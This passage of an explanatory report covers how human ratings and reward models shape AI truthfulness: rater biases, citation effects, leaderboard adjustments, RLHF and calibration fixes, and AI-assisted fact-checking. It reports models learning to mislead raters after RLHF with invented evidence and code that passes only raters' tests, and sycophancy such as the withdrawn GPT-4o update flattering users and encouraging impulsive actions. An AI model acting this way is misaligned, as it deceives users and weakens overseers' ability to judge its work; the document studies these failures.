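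Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for raters' preferences without deciding in advance which features to test. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each difference in words. A regression that controlled for length then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning. They applied the method to seven datasets, and some of the results concern doubt, refusal or false claims:

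| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
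| Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | −3 |

The first result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding but isn't an independent replication, because both come from the same Anthropic data. It also combines hedging with deflecting the question, which raters could dislike for other reasons. The PRISM result is the opposite, so raters don't favor certainty in every setting. People who ask about abortion or religion may want a neutral answer, while people who ask Reddit for advice may want a definite one.

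None of these figures is much evidence about factual questions. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate raters' choices on those prompts. They also point out that a model can learn features that don't cause raters' choices. For example, a reward model can learn to penalize hedges even if raters object only to the errors that come with them.

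Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, come closer to separating wording from accuracy. They analyzed 128,317 English-language votes that people cast on Arena in mid-2024 and mid-2025. One AI model, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, and another identified tentative and assertive wording. The regression then estimated how often an answer would beat one that was otherwise the same in accuracy, measured style and source model:

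| Difference from the other answer | Chance of winning, for an average user |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains assertive wording | 49% |
| Contains tentative wording | 48% |

Tentative wording has a weight of −0.10 and assertive wording −0.05. A small penalty for hedging therefore remains after controlling for accuracy, and again there is no reward for emphasis. Length matters much more. An extra standard deviation of length more than makes up for the difference between a 10 and a 7, the score the instructions allow for an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim.

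Preferences also vary a lot around the average. Taken at face value, the estimated spread implies that about 37% of users favor tentative wording. But the analysis doesn't link votes by the same user, so some of that spread may come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions.

The regression gives a hedge the same weight whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't show whether people mind a hedge less when the answer is doubtful. They would have to for votes to reward honest uncertainty. Adding a separate term for hedges on inaccurate answers could help test this with the same votes. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues tested it.

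### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can make an answer look reliable without making it correct. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a version of Arena for models that search the web and collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it.

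Votes rose almost equally with the number of supporting citations (a weight of 0.29) and the number of irrelevant ones (0.27). The researchers standardized the features, so an answer that led by one standard deviation on either count would win an otherwise even contest about 57% of the time. The number of citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users. The result fits that explanation, but answers with more cited claims of any kind also tend to contain more content, which users may have liked. Many of the bad citations would also have been hard to spot without opening the page and reading it closely, because some pages were on a related subject and some claims differed only subtly from the page's content. The result for contradicting citations is weaker evidence,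 because such citations are probably uncommon and 800 conversations may be too few to detect a penalty for them.

Answers that cited Wikipedia received slightly fewer votes (a weight of −0.07), while those that cited social media received slightly more (0.06). This may reflect how well the sources fit the questions rather than how much people trusted them. When the researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they noticed that its articles were often too broad for the question or unsuitable for questions about current events.

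Researchers who judge answers in their own field seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena dataset, made by 102 researchers, and 169 from the ResearchQA dataset, made by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. Both groups could open the cited sources.

| One-standard-deviation lead in | Change in win rate, SciArena | Change in win rate, ResearchQA |
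|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |

This result does not necessarily contradict the Search Arena result, because the two regressions measure different things. Hou and colleagues hold the variety of sources fixed, so extra citations in their regression are mostly repeated citations of the same sources. Miroyan and colleagues count citations without separating new sources from repeated ones. People who like a range of sources and dislike repetition could produce both results, whatever their expertise.

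Penalizing mismatched citations is sensible, since a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list may be invented. But a reader can see this mismatch without opening a source. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their study doesn't show that experts would have caught the irrelevant citations that Search Arena users accepted.

### Adjusting leaderboards for style

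Public leaderboards use the same kind of regression to reduce the advantage of long and heavily formatted answers. They estimate how much length and formatting affect the votes, then rank models by their scores with those effects removed. The adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The adjustment can change rankings substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In Zilinskas and colleagues' research data, adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

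The adjustment for length and formatting does not measure truth. If two models write answers of the same length with the same amount of formatting, but one invents twice as many facts, the adjustment changes both scores equally. Any inventions that voters missed still count in that model's favor. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the change in a model's rating after adjustment for formatting had a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily it formats its answers, so the adjustment does what its designers intended.

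Adjusting for length and formatting may even remove useful information, because a longer answer can be more complete and a better model may organize its answers more clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't use votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though none of these differences was clearly larger than chance.

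This comparison couldn't test the most striking changes, because the index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium. A general ability score also doesn't measure factual accuracy. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which lets readers see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

A leaderboard score also gives only a rough picture of how versions of the same model compare. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between such versions were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. They reason that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting the scores barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but a developer who wants to know how users react to a new version that hedges more should look at direct comparisons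 with the old one.

### Votes compared with accuracy

Counting ties as half a win, Fradkin and colleagues report that the more accurate answer won 58% of Arena comparisons in which the two answers had different accuracy scores. It won 64% when the scores fell into different bands (low, middle or high). Voters therefore do better than chance, but a single vote is weak evidence about which answer is more accurate.

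Errors by the AI judge would generally pull these figures towards 50%. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same band as the first judge, but moved more than half of the first judge's middle-band answers to another band. Both judges saw only the prompt and the answer, not the user's vote. Fradkin and colleagues don't report checking the scores against human fact-checkers, so an invented detail that misled voters may have misled the judges too.

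Human checks exist only on a much smaller scale. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Many of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers and invented books by real authors, and some were statistics that reputable sources also repeat. One user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how often people choose the less accurate answer, but they show that noticing errors depends heavily on what the user already knows.

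Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 Search Arena comparisons, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were excluded. Users therefore weren't voting at random, but this agreement doesn't show that their votes were accurate, and the experts may not have known what the user wanted from the prompt.

Votes carry more information about quality than these percentages might suggest. Judged accuracy had the largest effect in Fradkin and colleagues' regression. An answer with a perfect accuracy score would beat an otherwise similar one with a score of 3 about 79% of the time. Many votes together can also reveal a small difference in quality. If the better of two models wins 54% of votes, it has about a 99% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent votes. But a model that wins 54% of votes only because its answers are longer has the same chance of being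 ahead.

Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they couldn't influence votes. Over 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well overall, but people significantly preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact. They may have recognized better information, although the researchers note that search-based answers also contain more precise dates, names and statistics, which could attract votes whether or not they are correct.

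### Taste and unstable judgments

Two people can disagree about an answer without either making a mistake. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table, even though tables help slightly on average, and that 46% dislike emoji. In their simulations, 53% of users had a different best model from the average user. A leaderboard that combines these votes into one ranking loses information about such differences in taste.

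Users also seem to differ in how much they care about accuracy. In the main version of the regression, 16% of users give it no weight. A version with three groups predicts the votes better. In that version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. These groups may not be fixed types of people. Accuracy mattered less on prompts where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, and some apparent indifference may come from errors in the AI judge's scores.

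Other ratings may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the prompt and response were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 57% of them, as with the greeting, and had made up an opinion on the spot in 32%. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These percentages describe only ratings already known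 to be inconsistent, and deciding whether someone had no opinion or made one up is partly a matter of judgment.

Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

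Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording. Raters' standards can also change over time, which would make old and new votes hard to compare. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies Arena votes on fixed versions of models that people judged over many months, and argues that raters have become more demanding.

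Random inconsistency mostly makes preferences look weaker than they are. If a fifth of votes were coin flips, an answer that won 60% of the remaining votes would win 58% overall. In PluriHarms, however, the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones, so the inconsistency wasn't purely random. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

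They also accept that many comparisons measure real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. A factual error makes an answer clearly worse only to a rater who notices it.

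## What happens when models are trained on human ratings

A model trained on ratings can earn higher scores by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to notice. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened, because raters approve more answers in either case. To find out, they have to compare the raters' verdicts with known correct answers before and after training.

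### Errors that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for reading and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, whose passages are about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Each question had two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

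Thirty-five native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to reading questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dismissed careless raters during a training round, and they paid more for correct judgments. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

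For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, a task-specific one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one based on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to build a reward model for programming, so they imitated how raters tested programs. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

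| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

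Wen and colleagues calculated the rise in false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions don't explain it. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. Raters also didn't try less hard. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

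The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant and its earlier arguments often contradicted themselves. The trained model argued consistently for one option and backed it with plausible quotations and statistics. Programs written after training were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program failed a test the rater wrote but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

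As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for being correct. Raters judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the programming task, raters also became more confident and better calibrated.

The reading control is harder to interpret because its reward ignored the quality of the argument. The arguments were often unconvincing, so raters chose "not sure", which Wen and colleagues counted as disagreeing with the model. Raters accepted fewer errors partly because the arguments were poor. If the arguments had been better, raters might have accepted more of the model's errors.

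### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. During training, the software cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of examples as no longer having enough information to settle the question. The reward models' input did not include any of the passage.

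The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. In the detection-rate model, this means the reward detected almost no errors, so training could improve little besides how persuasive the answers sounded.

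They then repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which had to explain its reasoning before answering. This time, Llama 3.1 and the reward model both saw the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The rerun covers only one of the three settings, and Llama 3.1 is itself a 2024 model.

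Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so the improvement in accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more convincing. If the false acceptance rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%, even though raters would miss more of the remaining errors.

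Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because real raters also lack the time to check long documents. That is true of some rating work. But they didn't mention the shortened passages in their paper, and they presented their setup as standard practice, although a developer would normally try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about.

The raters' results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after RLHF, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, especially for reading. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, the software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on the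 programming task. They accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much these experiments show about the size of that incentive.

### Reward models that favor stated confidence

Reward models can also give higher scores to an answer just because it states high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of answers from RewardBench, a test set of preferred and rejected answers. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was preferred or rejected. The copies were otherwise identical, so differences in accuracy can't explain this result, though they might explain the results of the studies of hedges in human preference data.

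Raters may never have expressed this preference themselves. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward models may have generalized from confident wording or learned to associate high numbers with good answers.

Models also reported higher confidence after RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, their confidence scores varied widely before RLHF and were mostly high afterwards.

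The effect on calibration depended on the training prompts. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model and tested it on six question sets. When the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, its calibration error fell on four of the six sets, although their summary is that ordinary RLHF harms calibration. When some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model scored the stated confidence too, calibration error rose on five of the six sets. AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, which means the model's stated confidence had become almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

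### Two repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the bias. Both modify proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm commonly used to adjust the language model during RLHF.

PPO-M changes the reward model before the language model's training begins. Leng and colleagues take existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keep those with a clear difference in score, and attach a high and a low confidence score to each answer. They then train the reward model further to reduce the average of

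−log σ( r(x, y₁, high) − r(x, y₁, low) ) − log σ( r(x, y₂, low) − r(x, y₂, high) )

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. The first term teaches the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers, and the second teaches it to favor low confidence on rejected ones. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets a reward r̂ for the remaining text, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, r̄. The language model then receives

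r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2 in the experiments. After each batch of answers, the new running average is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the batch's average.

Suppose the running average reward is 1.0. A reward of 1.5 becomes 1.9 if the model said it was 90% sure and 1.1 if it said 10%. A reward of 0.5 becomes 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for answers that score above average.

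For Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA questions directly, the results were:

| Training | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.21 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

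With direct answers, both repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, gave Llama 3 a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO on all six question sets. They had little effect on its conversational ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama 3 scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

Discrimination improved much less. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M raised AUC on three of the six sets and lowered it on the other three. On CommonsenseQA, the PPO-C model's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its confidence scores still did a poor job of separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

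Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C requires anyone to check which answers are true, which saves work but limits what the methods can fix. If raters preferred a false answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in that answer. PPO-C has the same problem if the reward model gives a false answer a high score.

PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule. Because the adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, extreme confidence always gives the highest expected reward. In the example above, suppose an answer has a 60% chance of getting 1.5 and a 40% chance of getting 0.5. Stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 1.12, but stating 100% gives 1.20. Leng and colleagues' models still became better calibrated, but longer training could teach a model to exaggerate.

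A developer who knows the correct answers can reward calibration directly by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it works only on questions with a reliable reference answer. On open-ended questions, a developer would again depend on raters noticing errors.

### Hedges in newer reward models

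Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested hedged sentences instead of numerical scores. They examined five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order:

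r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A correct answer should score higher than a wrong one, however it is worded. Expressing doubt should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

The reward models mostly broke the last part of this order by scoring plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, though one model scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on one question set. These counts don't show how large the score gap is, because a reward model that gives plain answers even a tiny bonus will always score the plain version higher when two answers are otherwise identical.

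The comparison between correct and wrong answers is better evidence that the penalty is large. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models chose it over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer ones. In many cases, then, hedging lowered a correct answer's score by more than being correct raised it.

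Fein and colleagues tried to remove this penalty without retraining the reward models. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. If h is the list for a new answer and p is that direction scaled to length 1, the repair replaces h with

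h − (p·h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then scores what remains. For the leaderboard's top model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this had the following effect:

| How often the reward model preferred | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
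| a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, on questions it got right | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, on questions it got wrong | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Across the five reward models, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer shrank to less than two points, and for two models the penalty became a small bonus. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

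The last two rows suggest that the reward model had some information about its own uncertainty, which the bias against hedging had hidden. After the repair, it tended to score plain wording higher on questions it could answer and hedged wording higher on questions it couldn't. But it scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones less than half the time, so the repair did more to remove the penalty for hedging than to reliably reward hedging when it was justified.

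The repair also worked less well on explicit confidence labels. When the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" to answers, the full repair roughly doubled the correlation between one reward model's preferred label and its correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leaderboard's top model, the full repair lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and a weaker version left it about the same. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the reward models repaired for hedging, so it's unknown whether such a model would express doubt at the right times.

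### Where reward models exaggerate human tastes

Raters are only slightly biased against hedges in the available preference data, so the much larger penalty in reward models may partly be an exaggeration of that bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for exaggeration in five other features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models.

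The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs and on more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions while the reward model tended to favor them.

A small imbalance in the training data may be enough to cause this. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18 for jargon. The bonus would rarely matter if two answers differed in other important ways, but it would decide every comparison between otherwise identical answers.

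The result for vagueness bears most directly on truth. Broad statements are harder to disprove than exact dates and figures, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less for this reason. Vagueness is different from honest doubt. "Exercise supports health" sounds certain but conveys little, while a hedged answer such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" gives the reader something to check. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test hedges, so their results can't show how much of the penalty that Fein and colleagues found is exaggeration.

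The researchers also tried to correct the reward models by adding training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% when the exaggerated feature was agreeing with the user. The reward models had already favored agreeable answers less often than people did, so training them to penalize agreement widened the gap.

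### Agreement with the user

A rater who already believes something false may prefer an answer that repeats it, whether or not it sounds confident. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants showed this kind of sycophancy across four writing tasks. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

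Wen and colleagues point out that the human tests in that study used answers from a model instructed to deceive. The tests show that people can fall for persuasive agreement, but not how often ordinary models produce it.

Later work suggests that the pressure to agree varies from case to case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of preference data, including Arena votes and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Preferring agreement therefore does not always mean preferring a false answer. Even a small preference for agreement could still matter in cases where agreeing is inappropriate, because training can amplify it, as Shapira and colleagues showed.

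Newer reward models still favor users' wrong suggestions, even on questions they otherwise score correctly. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models then favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The method that had reduced the penalty for hedging did not work here. Any reduction in agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems, apparently because the reward models represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways.

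### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

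OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. One update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and noted that the model's memory of past conversations could also make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company didn't publish an experiment that separated these causes.

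The case is therefore weaker evidence about paid raters than about user feedback. A contractor usually judges answers to someone else's question, while a ChatGPT user may be rating a reply to their own opinion or personal problem. OpenAI also gave no figures for factual accuracy, so its account doesn't show whether the updated model made more false statements.

OpenAI's release of the update shows how approval can mislead a developer. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

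The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Afterwards, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a release, even when user tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases.

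## Experiments on helping raters check facts

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test its models for more kinds of failure. Developers can also try to make ratings more accurate by giving raters evidence, an AI assistant, opposing arguments, better pay or more time. Researchers have tested several of these measures. Raters often become more accurate when an AI assistant is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so the overall effect depends heavily on how often the assistant is right.

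### Dividing the work between people and an AI checker

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The paper gives "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" as a typical example, from an answer about why some lakes are green.

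The researchers also built an AI checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the checker's confidence.

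In the first wave, 475 people from the research platform Prolific judged the sentences without AI help but could search the web. They rated about 25 sentences an hour. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6% and the AI checker 87.7%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.) If every sentence had been equally hard and raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Many raters must therefore have been wrong about the same sentences.

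The AI checker was less accurate when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. At the raters' average speed, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours. Having raters check all 1,918 sentences this way would take about 419 hours and be less accurate than combining their verdicts with the AI's.

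Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. But a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

Three other raters with special training in fact-checking labeled each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they don't give an error rate. The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% is about 31 sentences, so even a small share of wrong labels could matter, especially if they were concentrated among the hardest sentences.

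The results also combine true and false sentences, so they don't show how many false ones raters accepted. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers scored that as an error, so raters got no credit for admitting doubt.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the AI checker's output and gave a tenth group no help. Each group had about 72 people. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

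| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

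(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.)

Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict on its own didn't cause significant over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

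Raters may have ignored the opposed arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained their model to argue for both sides, so the experiment was a weak test of debate.

It is slightly uncertain how much the evidence helped. One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain from six points to four. However, the separate figures for right and wrong AI verdicts fit 67.3%. The quotations may also have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, the experiment shows that raters can use good evidence better than this AI could, but it doesn't show that they can resist misleading evidence.

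Jain and colleagues then gave the quotations to another 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave the study's best overall result, 91.3%.

The evidence may not explain all of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The lower figure came from first-wave raters, while the later group was open to anyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed.

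### Raters with more practice

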